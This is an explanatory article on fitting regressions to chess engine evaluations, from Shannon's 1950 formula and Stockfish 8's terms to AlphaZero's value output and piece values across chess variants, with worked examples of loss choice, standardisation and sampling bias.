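# Regressing Game-Engine Evaluations onto Human Concepts such as Material and Mobility

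## How engines score a position and how a regression is fitted to the score

A chess engine is a program that analyses chess positions and chooses moves. Nearly every engine has a search, which plays out possible continuations, and an evaluation function, which turns a position into a single number for how well one side stands. For most of the history of computer chess, programmers wrote the evaluation function by hand, using concepts players already talked about, such as who has more pieces, whose pieces have more room, and whose king is exposed. Since the late 2010s, the strongest engines have used neural networks instead. A network still outputs one number per position, but programmers did not choose the terms behind that number, and the output includes no explanation of it.

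Regression, the standard statistical technique for predicting one quantity from others, is one way to recover some of the reasons behind a network's score. Researchers record the network's score for many positions and measure human concepts in each, such as material (the pieces each side has) and mobility (how many squares or moves those pieces have available). They then find the weights on these concepts that best reproduce the network's scores. The result looks a lot like the formulas programmers used to write, but it is less clear whether it can be interpreted the same way. That depends on details of both the old formulas and the fitting.

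### Shannon's formula

Hand-written evaluation functions go back to Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), which first describes an exact function that gives +1 to any position White can force to a win, 0 to a draw and −1 to a loss. Such a function exists in principle, since chess is finite and both players can see the whole position, but computing it is infeasible. Shannon put the number of possible games at about 10¹²⁰, so a machine checking one per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

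Good players manage without it, by judging positions approximately, and Shannon wrote down a crude version of what they do:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

On the left, P stands for the position. On the right, Δ means White's count minus Black's, and K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. These material terms use the values usually taught to beginners, which are 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The king is given 200 so that checkmate outweighs everything else. D, S and I count weak pawns that are doubled (two on the same file), backward (left behind by their neighbours) and isolated (no friendly pawn on an adjacent file), respectively. M is mobility, which Shannon suggested measuring as the number of legal moves.

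Suppose White is a pawn up, but also has one more doubled pawn than Black and four fewer legal moves. The formula gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1, so the doubled pawn and lower mobility cancel most of the extra pawn's value. Each coefficient works as an exchange rate, so ten legal moves are worth a pawn. Shannon offered the formula only as an illustration, and the 0.5 and 0.1 were his own rough estimates. He held that chess principles "only have a kind of statistical validity" and that probably every one of them has counterexamples. He stated the piece values with the proviso "other things being equal (!)". The same proviso applies to a fitted weight, which describes the effect of one concept while the other concepts in the model are held constant.

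He also restricted the formula to fairly quiet positions. In the middle of a queen exchange, when White has captured and Black is about to recapture, the count puts White a queen ahead even though the lead will disappear on the next move. Shannon wanted the machine to search forward until it reached a quiet enough position, apply f there, and work backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. The evaluation function then does not have to account for captures in progress, because the search deals with them.

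People were concerned from the start that an evaluation could include only what a machine could count. Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, observed that a skilled player's concepts are subtle and complex, and that programming a computer would mean reducing them to their simplest form. The number of legal moves is one such reduction, and it leaves out part of what a player means by calling a bishop "active".

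### The Stockfish 8 terms

By version 8, Stockfish, a free and open-source engine, had a much longer formula of the same type. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the central study on this subject, took its higher-level concepts from that formula. It defines a concept broadly, as any function that turns a position into a number. Whether the player to move has both bishops is a concept with the values 0 and 1, and the entire Stockfish score is a concept too. The study's regression used six of the Stockfish 8 terms.

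| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Material | The pieces on the board, each at a preset value that changes with the phase of the game |
| Imbalance | Adjustments for the mix of pieces, such as a bonus for two bishops against a bishop and a knight |
| Mobility | A score that depends on how many squares the pieces attack |
| King safety | The number and type of pieces attacking squares around the king, the strength of its shelter, the pawns near it, and a penalty for standing on a flank without pawns |
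| Threats | Undefended pieces, pawns that can safely advance to attack something bigger, rooks bearing on a target through another piece, and similar tactical pressure |
| Space | Safe squares for knights and bishops on the four central files, on ranks 2 to 4 |

Stockfish 8 computes each term for both sides and takes the difference. It keeps separate middlegame and endgame values and blends them according to how far the game has progressed. McGrath and colleagues used the blended differences, which Stockfish adds to its total score. The formula has other terms for pawn structure, passed pawns (pawns with no enemy pawn left to stop them) and each type of piece.

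Some of these numbers match ordinary chess terms less closely than their names suggest. Players use "space" loosely for the territory a side controls. Stockfish counts squares in a particular block, and a safe square counts twice if it lies behind one of the side's own pawns, according to *Space*, an entry in the ChessProgramming.org wiki. The threats term mixes a fact (this rook is undefended) with a judgement of how much the fact matters. A regression weight on threats therefore rescales a valuation that Stockfish's programmers had already made. It cannot distinguish an engine that misses undefended rooks from one that detects them but weights them differently. McGrath and colleagues concede that the choice of Stockfish 8 is arbitrary in this sense, because another engine, or another version of Stockfish, would supply different numbers under the same names, and no grandmaster's judgement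 is equivalent to any of them.

Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written formula from the code in August 2023, by which time it was about 250 Elo points weaker than their neural network, according to the project's wiki as quoted in a Lichess forum post, *SF wiki exploration*. A gap of 250 points on the Elo rating scale means that the stronger side can expect about 81% of the points. Researchers still use the formula, and its weakness matters little to them. They need a large set of human chess ideas that a program can compute for any position without asking a grandmaster, and the formula's named parts provide one.

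Another reason to use Stockfish 8 is continuity with older work. McGrath and colleagues chose that version because the 2019 book *Game Changer*, by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, had already described at length how AlphaZero's play differs from it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the same reason for using Stockfish 8 terms on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. For each legal move, they computed how much the move changes a term such as king safety, rather than predicting the engine's value. They then averaged those changes, weighted by the network's move probabilities, to see whether the network favours moves that raise or lower the term. They list as a limitation that the terms are proxies, since the network probably encodes features that do not map cleanly onto them.

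Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, built an assistant that occasionally overrides a human player's move. They used ten middlegame terms from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation to describe the positions in which it intervenes, sorting each term's values into low, medium and high and comparing how often each category occurred with and without an intervention. For players rated 800, positions with an especially weak enemy king were about 19 percentage points more common among the interventions. The assistant never used the terms. Narayanan and colleagues warn against concluding that it had learned them or that they drove its decisions, and the same warning applies to a regression.

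### The AlphaZero network

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and a value output, which is a number between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win) for the player whose turn it is. In the version that McGrath and colleagues studied, the input describes the current position and the seven before it, plus castling rights, repetitions and move counters, always from the point of view of the side to move. The input passes through twenty blocks of computation in sequence. Each block outputs 16,384 numbers called activations, and two small final sections turn the last block's activations into the move probabilities and the value.

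A tree search explores continuations from the current position, guided by the network's move probabilities, and uses the network to value the positions it reaches. Training begins with random parameters. AlphaZero plays games against itself, running 800 search simulations for each move, and an optimiser adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its value output closer to the final result of the game. As the network improves, it produces better games for further training. McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps and saved a copy, called a checkpoint, every thousand steps.

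The network's training uses no human games and no terms for material or mobility. If a few human concepts predict its value output well, we have therefore discovered something about the network. The same finding would be trivial for Stockfish 8, because programmers wrote those concepts into its evaluation function.

The regressions concern the network alone, with the search switched off, because McGrath and colleagues wanted the "intuitive" part of AlphaZero's chess, its assessment of a position before any calculation. The value output ranges from −1 to +1, like Shannon's exact function, but it is graded, like his approximate one. It predicts how the game would end if AlphaZero played both sides using search, so a theoretically drawn position that AlphaZero usually wins against itself should get a value well above 0. Because the network receives positions in the middle of exchanges as well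 as quiet ones, it has to do some of the work that Shannon assigned to search.

### Fitting the weights

Shannon chose his weights and the formula then produced scores. A value regression runs this backwards, with the scores given and the weights unknown. McGrath and colleagues used the model

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is the list of concept scores for one position, each calculated as the score for the player to move minus the opponent's. The list w holds one weight per concept, and w·c is the sum of each score times its weight, w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + ⋯. The bias b is a constant. When the players are level on every concept, the prediction is tanh(b), so b can account for any average advantage of having the move. The predicted value is written v̂ to distinguish it from v, the network's actual value output.

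The function tanh maps any number into the range between −1 and +1. It is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens towards both ends. The value output lies in the same range, so a plain weighted sum would fit it poorly. For a side with two extra queens, the sum would be above +1, the value of a certain win. AlphaZero's value calculation also ends with a tanh, so the regression keeps the network's last step and replaces everything before it with a short weighted sum.

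To illustrate the flattening with invented numbers, suppose a pawn has weight 0.2, the other pieces keep the traditional ratios of 3, 5 and 9, and b is zero.

| Advantage | w·c | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| One pawn | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| One knight | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| One rook | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| One queen | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| One queen and one pawn | 2.0 | 0.96 |

The queen's weight is nine times the pawn's, but its predicted value is less than five times as large. An extra pawn adds 0.20 to the predicted value in a level position, but only 0.02 when the side is already a queen up, because the value is then already close to certainty. So a concept's weight is the amount the value rises per unit of the concept only when the position is close to equal.

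Each concept has a constant effect on the log-odds scale. If the value v is converted to an expected score E = (v + 1)/2, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts a draw as half, the model becomes log(E/(1 − E)) = 2(w·c + b), the ordinary logistic form. Adding one unit of a concept with weight 0.2 then multiplies the odds E/(1 − E) by e^0.4, about 1.5, whether the player is level or a queen ahead. Traditional piece values are ratios of these weights, so dividing each piece's weight by the pawn's gives 1, 3, 5 and 9. DeepMind researchers have recovered values close to the textbook ones from AlphaZero in this way.

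Ratios work for pieces because knights and pawns can both be counted, but king safety and space have no common unit. McGrath and colleagues therefore divided each of the six Stockfish terms by its standard deviation, a measure of its spread across the sample, before fitting them. A standardised weight gives the effect of a typical-sized difference in the concept, so terms on different scales can be compared. However, standardised weights depend on the set of positions as well as the engine. For example, a material term measured in pawns with a raw weight of 0.2 has a standardised weight of 0.4 in a sample where material differences have a standard deviation of 2 pawns. In a sample of more even games, with a standard deviation of 1 pawn, the standardised weight is 0.2 for the same engine.

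McGrath and colleagues took positions from human games in the ChessBase archive, removed duplicates, and fitted the model to 100,000 of the remaining positions. They refitted it at each checkpoint. Because the positions and concept scores stayed the same, a regression weight could change between checkpoints only because the network's values had changed.

Fitting the regression means choosing w and b to make the prediction errors as small as possible, which requires a rule for combining those errors. Suppose the network gives four positions the values 0.9, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.8, and a regression predicts 0.7, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.9. The residuals, true value minus predicted value, are 0.2, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.1. The L1 loss is the average of their absolute values, here 0.15. The more common L2 loss averages their squares, so one large error can count for more than several small ones. McGrath and colleagues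 minimised the L1 loss because they found that the L2 loss gave piece weights that were systematically too low. A plausible cause is Shannon's queen exchange. A sample of ordinary game positions includes some in which a side is a queen ahead for exactly one move. The network's value for these positions is near zero, so the error is very large, and squaring it gives them a strong influence on the fit, which lowers the queen's weight.

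A model can also do well on the positions used to fit it by picking up patterns that occur in them by chance, so it needs to be tested on other positions. McGrath and colleagues set aside 30,000 for this purpose, the held-out test positions. If the model does well on them, the relationship carries over to positions of the same kind, but it may not carry over to a different kind, such as composed puzzles.

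A common measure of success is the share of variance explained, written r²:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared differences between the true values and their mean)

A perfect prediction gives an r² of 1. A model that ignores the position and always predicts the average gives 0, and a bad model can score below 0 on held-out data. In the example of four positions, the true values average 0, their squares sum to 1.50 and the squared residuals sum to 0.10, so r² is about 0.93. A regression can have stable, sensible-looking weights and still have a low r². The weights then describe only the part of the value output that the listed concepts account for.

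### Value regression and probing

McGrath and colleagues also fitted linear models called probes to the same network, and these are easy to confuse with the regressions. A probe works in the other direction, predicting a concept from the network's internal activations.

| | Value regression | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Five piece-count differences or six Stockfish terms | 16,384 activations from one layer |
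| Predicts | The value output | One concept |
| Error minimised | Average absolute error (L1 loss) | Average squared error |
| Charge on the weights | None | L1 penalty |

A successful probe for mobility means that a weighted sum of the activations at that layer can recover mobility, but the network may not use it. Piece counts are the clearest case. McGrath and colleagues could recover each side's piece counts at every layer and every stage of training, including the very beginning, when the parameters were random and the value output could not yet reflect what a piece is worth. This was possible because the counts are in the input and remain recoverable in later layers. In a value regression, a large weight on mobility means that the value output rises and falls with mobility, other listed concepts being equal. The network might achieve this through another feature that tends to accompany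 mobility, without computing anything like Stockfish's mobility score. Neither method establishes that a concept causes the value. That would require changing the concept while leaving the rest of the position alone, which is rarely possible in chess because moving a piece to give it more squares also changes the threats and the king's shelter.

The name "L1" adds to the confusion because it refers to both a loss and a penalty. The L1 loss measures prediction errors. The L1 penalty is a constant λ times the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, added to the error during fitting, and it can remove inputs by setting their weights to zero. In the simplest case, where the error grows as (w − a)² when a weight w departs from its best unpenalised value a, the penalty moves the optimum towards zero by λ/2, or to exactly zero if a is within λ/2 of zero. With λ = 0.01, one of the settings McGrath and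 colleagues tried, a weight of 0.5 would shrink to 0.495 and a weight of 0.004 would become zero. A probe needs some such constraint because, with 16,384 inputs and 100,000 positions, it could otherwise fit a good deal of noise. The value regression doesn't need one because it estimates at most six weights and a bias from a sample of the same size. It is small because people chose a short list of concepts in advance, and a concept missing from the list gets no weight however much the network depends on it.

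## Piece values from AlphaZero's own games under ten rule sets

The shortest useful list of concepts contains only piece counts. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) used such a list to study nine changes to the rules of chess. One coauthor, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, had publicly championed chess without castling. A player new to a variant needs a rough idea of which exchanges are good, so the team estimated what each piece was worth in every variant and in classical chess.

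The model has the tanh form explained earlier, but it predicts the result of the game, whereas a value regression predicts the network's value output. Their weights therefore have different meanings, even though they look the same.

### The games and the fit

The team trained a separate AlphaZero network from scratch for each of the ten rule sets, for a million steps and with the same settings. Each trained system then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move. AlphaZero plays almost deterministically under fixed conditions, so the team added randomness to keep it from repeating games. For the first 20 plies (a ply is one move by one player), it picked moves at random, favouring those its search had visited more often. After that it always played its top choice.

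For each position, Tomašev and colleagues counted the pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens of the player to move and subtracted the opponent's count of each. These five differences and a constant form the list of inputs, d. The target z is +1 if the player to move went on to win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They chose the weights w that minimised the average of (z − tanh(w·d))², then divided each piece's weight by the pawn's.

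They do not state how many positions they took from each game. They mention "10,000 AlphaZero self-play board positions", which matches the number of games and suggests one position from each. Their formula specifies only a position and a result drawn from the games, and the team's later journal article, *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, is no more specific. The number matters because all the positions in a game share one result, so fifty positions from a single game contain much less information about winning than fifty from separate games.

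The published values have no error bars, but a larger study gives some idea of how wide they might be. Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, fitted a similar model to human games from the online server Lichess. With about three million positions, one per game, his 95% intervals were about ±0.7% of the estimate for the pawn and ±0.65% for the queen. With 10,000 positions, they would be about 17 times wider, or roughly ±12% for the pawn and ±11% for the queen. If the two errors were independent, a queen estimated at 9.5 pawns could be worth about 8 to 11. This is only a rough guide, because AlphaZero's games contain a different mix of results and imbalances, but it is a reason to ignore small differences between variants.

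### Why stronger pawns lower the other values

The table shows classical chess and six of the variants, with the pawn equal to 1 in every row.

| Rule set | Change to the rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| No-castling | Castling is illegal | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate=win | Forcing stalemate wins the game | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
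| Pawn-back | Pawns can also step back one square | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns can also advance two squares from the third rank | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.3 |
| Torpedo | Pawns can advance two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can also move one square sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The other three variants ban castling for the first ten moves, limit pawns to single steps, or allow players to capture their own pieces. Piece values in all three are close to the classical ones. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the method's estimates for the variants are probably about right because it roughly recovers the familiar values for classical chess. Its value for the classical rook, 5.63, is slightly above the range of 4.5 to 5.5 they quote from existing systems.

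The large changes come from rules that give pawns more freedom. A pawn on its starting square needs five moves to promote in classical chess but only three in Torpedo chess, and 28.7% of the Torpedo games included a promotion by a two-square advance. In Pawn-sideways chess, pawns can leave a bad formation, so permanent pawn weaknesses disappear. Both changes should make an extra pawn more useful for winning. Each piece's value is its weight divided by the pawn's weight, so a higher pawn weight lowers all the other values even if those pieces are as useful as before. For example, a knight with a weight of 0.6 is worth 3 pawns if the pawn's weight is 0.2, but 2 pawns if it is 0.3.

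Dividing by the knight's weight instead makes it easier to see what changed.

| Rule set | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.33 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.85 | 3.11 |
| Torpedo | 0.44 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.59 | 3.16 |
| Pawn-sideways | 0.56 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.66 | 3.29 |

The values of the bishop and queen hardly change relative to the knight, while the pawn goes from a third of a knight to more than half. The rook loses 10 to 14% of its value, but it is also worth only 1.61 knights in Stalemate=win chess, where pawns move normally, so the loss shouldn't be attributed to the pawns.

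The ratios do not show the overall size of the weights, whichever piece is the denominator. If every weight halved, material would have much less influence on results, but the ratios would stay the same. Pav found a case close to this in Atomic chess, a variant in which each capture also destroys the capturing piece and any neighbouring pieces other than pawns. He expressed weights in rating points, where 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. A queen is worth about 10 pawns and 222 rating points in Atomic chess, compared with 9.6 pawns and 650 rating points in standard chess. The ratios for Torpedo and Pawn-sideways chess therefore cannot show how much influence the pawn gained and how much the other pieces lost.

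### Results and value outputs

The regression used z, the actual game outcome, rather than AlphaZero's value output v, which is a predicted outcome. Descriptions of this work sometimes confuse the two. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026), for example, attributes the values to the effect of piece counts on AlphaZero's "predicted game outcomes".

The two are closely related, since AlphaZero's training pushes v towards z by minimising a squared error. Suppose that v were exactly the average result of the sampled games from each position, and write g for the regression's prediction. Then

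E[(z − g)²] = E[(z − v)²] + E[(v − g)²]

where E means the average over positions and games. The first term on the right does not depend on the regression weights. Minimising the squared error against results would therefore give the same weights as minimising it against value outputs, apart from the extra noise in the results.

Real value outputs do not meet that condition exactly. In classical chess, White scored 54.1% in the self-play games at the end of training but 51.8% in the one-second games, or about 0.08 and 0.04 on the scale from −1 to +1. A network that predicted the training games perfectly would overestimate White's average result from the starting position in the one-second games.

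A network can also misjudge a whole class of positions without losing the games, because the search looks ahead before each move. If a network's value output ignored rooks entirely, the side with an extra rook could still win many games by searching ahead to captures and checkmates. A regression on game results would then give the rook a large weight, while a regression on the network's value outputs would give it a weight near zero. AlphaZero's piece values therefore describe how strongly extra material was associated with winning when two equal, very strong players searched for one second per move, not what the network computes.

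The choice of target also affects which error the fit should minimise. McGrath and colleagues minimised absolute error, which works for value outputs but would fail for game results. If the player to move wins (scored 1) 40% of the time in some type of position and draws (scored 0) otherwise, the average result is 0.4, and predicting 0.4 minimises the squared error. But the absolute error is smallest when the model predicts the median result, 0, so the model would treat a large advantage as a draw.

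Prediction errors also have different causes for game results and for network values. Two games can pass through the same position and end differently, so no model that uses only the position can explain all the variation in results. A fixed network with its search off always gives the same value for the same input, so if a regression predicts those values badly on a large sample, either the list of concepts or the form of the model is inadequate.

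### How the choice of positions changes the weights

In human games, the stronger player tends to win both material and the game, so a regression that ignores skill attributes some of its effect to material. Pav corrected for this by including the difference in ratings in his regression. The chess master Larry Kaufman compared each side's performance with its rating in nearly 300,000 games between players rated at least 2300, according to an account of his method reproduced in U.S. Chess Trust's *The Frank Berry U.S. Championship is Coming Up (May 13-21)*. AlphaZero's self-play games need no such correction because both sides are equally strong.

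Even when both sides are equally strong, the material differences in their games are not random. In Scotti's forum thread *Material imbalance evaluation*, the engine programmer H. G. Muller pointed out that decent players give up a knight for two pawns only when the pawns are unusually good, so statistics from their games overstate the value of two ordinary pawns. The same bias arises when a player gives up a piece for an attack.

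Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a side that is a knight down averages a result of −0.8 when it simply lost the knight, but 0 when it sacrificed the knight for an attack. If the sample contains no sacrifices, the fitted knight weight is 1.10, because tanh(1.10) is about 0.8. If 30% of the positions are sacrifices, the average result is −0.56 and the weight falls to 0.63. The knight is just as useful in both samples, but the regression has no input for the attack, so it subtracts the attack's value from the knight's.

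The bias can also go the other way. A player with a winning attack often gains material on the way to checkmate, and a regression on piece counts attributes the win to that material even though the attack would have won anyway.

Tomašev and colleagues observed that AlphaZero frequently exchanged a knight or bishop for two pawns in Pawn-sideways chess. This agrees with the estimates of 1.8 and 1.98 but is not fully independent evidence for them, because AlphaZero made those exchanges when its search favoured them, and the estimates come from those same games.

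Unfinished captures also distort the weights. When Pav removed positions in which the next move was a capture, the pawn's weight rose by 12%, the knight's by 33% and the queen's by 36%. The queen's value rose from 8.0 pawns to 9.6, although the players and rules were the same. Removing positions with a capture one ply later as well made little further difference. Pav calls the filter crude, since capturing material is also one of the ways to win. The published account of the AlphaZero fit mentions no such filter.

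The stage of the game matters even more. Between plies 10–20 and plies 90–100 of the human games, Pav's weight for a queen rose from 379 to 778 rating points, while the weight for a pawn that is not passed rose from 23 to 92. The queen's value in pawns therefore fell from about 16.5 to 8.5, so a sample with more late positions will produce different ratios.

AlphaZero's games probably supply more of those. In *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the median classical game at one minute per move lasted 68 moves per side, compared with about 32 in Pav's sample. AlphaZero's training doesn't reward quick wins, so it can play on for a long time in a won position. Tomašev and colleagues caution against treating the piece values as a gold standard because AlphaZero's games are longer and don't capture the full diversity of human play.

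Artificially removing pieces avoids the problem of sacrifices, because the player who is behind has received nothing in return. Pav had Stockfish 17.1 play hundreds of thousands of games against itself, many from starting positions with one or two pieces missing. Tang and colleagues instead removed single pieces from positions in grandmaster games and recorded how much Stockfish 17's evaluation changed. The table shows both sets of results beside the estimates from ordinary games, again in pawns.

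| Source of the estimate | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero self-play, results (Tomašev and colleagues) | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Human games, results, all positions (Pav) | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| Human games, results, no capture on the next move (Pav) | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| Stockfish self-play with pieces removed, results (Pav) | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
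| Pieces removed from grandmaster positions, Stockfish evaluation (Tang and colleagues) | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

The rook and queen are worth far less in the last two rows. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because Stockfish now ties its evaluation to the chances of a win, draw or loss, so removing more material from a side that is clearly losing changes the evaluation little. This explanation fits Pav's result less well, because his model uses odds and already allows for some flattening. He does not explain the low ratios.

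In Pav's unnormalised results, the queen's weight rose only from 379 points in early positions from human games to 460 in starting positions with a piece removed, while the pawn's rose from 23 to 93. Much of the fall in the queen-to-pawn ratio therefore comes from the pawn's higher weight. The pawn's weight may be lower in human games partly because players often give up a pawn in the opening for faster development. Pav also suggests that captures in progress lower the weights from human games, and that Stockfish is better at exploiting an extra piece.

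Regressing on game results requires playing a game from every position in the sample, but getting a value output takes only one pass through the network. Researchers can therefore take positions from human games, or edit them, and still measure the same network.

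## AlphaZero's value output regressed on piece counts

McGrath and colleagues regressed AlphaZero's value output on piece counts in positions from human games. Their first value regression uses the same five inputs as the fit to game results, but its target is the value output v of the network alone.

### The fit at each checkpoint

McGrath and colleagues took the 100,000 fitting positions and 30,000 test positions from 100,000 games picked at random from the ChessBase archive. For the piece-count regression, they used only positions in which at least one of the five counts differs between the players. Positions with equal counts carry no information about piece values, because the regression's prediction for them does not depend on the weights. A bishop against a knight passes the filter, although most players would call the material level. McGrath and colleagues do not state whether they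 counted the 100,000 fitting positions before or after filtering, but this makes little difference to the precision of the weights. Even if the filter removed nine positions in ten, 10,000 would remain to estimate five weights and a bias.

Refitting the weights at each checkpoint and dividing each one by the pawn's weight gave a curve for each piece, showing its value in pawns during training.

The start of each curve is erratic and hard to interpret because each piece's weight is divided by the pawn's weight, which is close to zero before the network has learned anything about pawns. A knight with a weight of 0.03 is worth 3 pawns if the pawn's weight is 0.01, but 15 pawns if it is 0.002.

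By about 128,000 training steps, roughly an eighth of the full million, the weights for knight, bishop, rook and queen have settled near their conventional values of 3, 3, 5 and 9. Each step uses a batch of 4,096 positions, so the network has processed about 524 million training examples by then, counting repeats. McGrath and colleagues plot the weights but don't give their numerical values, so they can't be compared closely with the 3.05, 3.33, 5.63 and 9.5 derived from AlphaZero's game results. The graph's error bars cover three networks, each trained from different random starting parameters, with three samples of positions per network.

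Games between checkpoints suggest that the early part of this learning mattered most in practice. Kramnik, a coauthor of the study, examined these games before he saw the other results. He judged that AlphaZero handled material crudely at 16,000 steps, losing pieces in complicated exchanges, but handled it well at 32,000. The later version won all 100 games between the two. So AlphaZero was already handling material well in its games some time before the fitted ratios settled.

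### Why the fit uses absolute error

McGrath and colleagues dropped squared error because it underestimated the piece weights. A small example shows how positions in the middle of an exchange can cause this.

Suppose the player to move is a queen down in ten positions. In nine of them, the player cannot win the queen back, and the network's value is −0.95. In the tenth, the player can recapture immediately, and the value is 0. With only one kind of imbalance and no bias term, the regression must give all ten positions the same prediction. The mean, about −0.85, minimises squared error. The median, −0.95, minimises absolute error, and the tenth position has no effect on it.

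Shrinking the prediction by about 10%, from −0.95 to −0.85, requires cutting the queen's weight by 30%, from 1.80 to 1.26, because tanh is nearly flat at this end of its range. A pawn's weight lies on the steep part of the curve, where a 10% smaller prediction reduces the weight by only about 10%. The table applies the same invented mixture, in which one position in ten has an immediate recapture, to four pieces whose true weights follow the traditional ratios.

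| Piece | Weight from absolute error | Weight from squared error | Value in pawns from squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Knight | 0.60 | 0.53 | 2.9 |
| Rook | 1.00 | 0.84 | 4.7 |
| Queen | 1.80 | 1.26 | 7.0 |

All the weights fall, but the queen's falls the most, so dividing by the pawn's weight does not remove the distortion. Similarly, in Pav's human games, excluding positions just before a capture raised the queen's weight three times as much as the pawn's.

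Positions from the middle of an exchange can also distort a fit that minimizes absolute error. In real data the nine ordinary positions would differ in value, so the tenth would shift the median slightly. If more than half of the positions with a missing queen came from the middle of an exchange, the median would be near zero and so would the weight. This could happen with human games, because players often resign soon after losing a queen for nothing, whereas queen exchanges occur in a large share of games. Positions with a queen against a rook and a bishop, or against two rooks, also help determine the queen's weight, and those imbalances tend to last.

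Squared error is also valid. A value of 0 is correct for a position in which a player has just lost a queen but can immediately take the opponent's, and the lower weight correctly describes the average value output for players who are a queen down on the count. Absolute error describes the typical such player, which makes its weight the better one to compare with textbook piece values, since those assume that no capture is in progress.

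It also affects how strong the evidence is. A weight can only be an underestimate relative to some other figure. If that figure was the textbook value, McGrath and colleagues chose the loss partly because it gave the familiar answer, and the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from a method fixed in advance. But unfinished exchanges are a good independent reason to use absolute error, and switching to it would not by itself produce 3, 3, 5 and 9 from a network that valued the pieces differently.

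### The missing measure of fit

McGrath and colleagues do not report a score for how well the five piece counts predict the value output on held-out positions in either the preprint or the journal article. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the network's evaluation the counts capture.

The weights cannot provide it. Two hypothetical networks each evaluate three positions in which the player to move is a pawn up and three in which that player is a pawn down.

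| | Values when a pawn up | Values when a pawn down | Fitted pawn weight | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Network B | −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4, −0.2, −0.8 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

For both networks, the median value is 0.2 with an extra pawn and −0.2 with one pawn fewer, so the L1 fit gives them the same pawn weight. The weight does not show that the networks differ. It fully describes network A's values, but network B's depend mostly on something else, and one of its positions with an extra pawn has a value of −0.4.

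The weights can have narrow error bars even when the regression fits poorly, because their precision also depends on the number of positions. In an ordinary linear regression with a single input that explains just 10% of the variance, 100,000 independent positions give a 95% interval of only about ±2% of the weight. Agreement among the three training runs shows only that the relationship is repeatable.

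Dividing by the pawn's weight also hides the overall size of the weights, as it did for the chess variants. In an otherwise level position, an extra queen worth 9 pawns gives a predicted value of 0.95 if the pawn's original weight is 0.2, but only 0.18 if it is 0.02. Our knowledge of chess makes the second case implausible for a network this strong, but the published ratios would be the same in both cases.

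Even without a measure of fit, the ratios show how the network typically trades off one type of piece against another, and how those trade-offs change during training. They don't show whether material accounts for most of the value output or a small part of it. The curves are flat after 128,000 steps, but the network's treatment of material could still be changing, because the ratios could stay the same while other features account for more and more of its evaluation.

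Because of the filter, even a high r² would apply only to positions with unequal piece counts. When the counts are equal, the model always predicts tanh(b), so it explains none of the differences in AlphaZero's value among those positions. Those are also the positions in which players most want to know why an engine prefers one side.

Outsiders cannot compute the missing figure because McGrath and colleagues did not release AlphaZero's code or network parameters, which they wrote would be technically infeasible to share. Anyone could run the same regression on a Leela Chess Zero network, which would at least indicate what to expect from a similar system.

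### Would any strong learner find the same values?

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so its agreement with human piece values could be evidence about concepts in general. Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, connects this agreement to the natural abstractions hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, very different learners in the same world tend to arrive at many of the same concepts, because those concepts reflect the structure of the world and not the design of the learner. Mini counts the approximate recovery of the 9-5-3-3-1 values and the results from probes as evidence for the hypothesis, but doesn't find them very surprising because chess is something of a toy example.

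People developed their piece values through centuries of play and teaching, while AlphaZero developed its own through self-play alone. Because neither learned from the other, their agreement on several separate ratios is unlikely to be a coincidence. The ratios must come from the game, since that is what people and AlphaZero have in common, and another strong learner should find them too.

Much of this argument holds up. It requires the ratios between piece values to depend on the rules, and AlphaZero's ratios did change across chess variants, although they came from game results rather than directly from the network.

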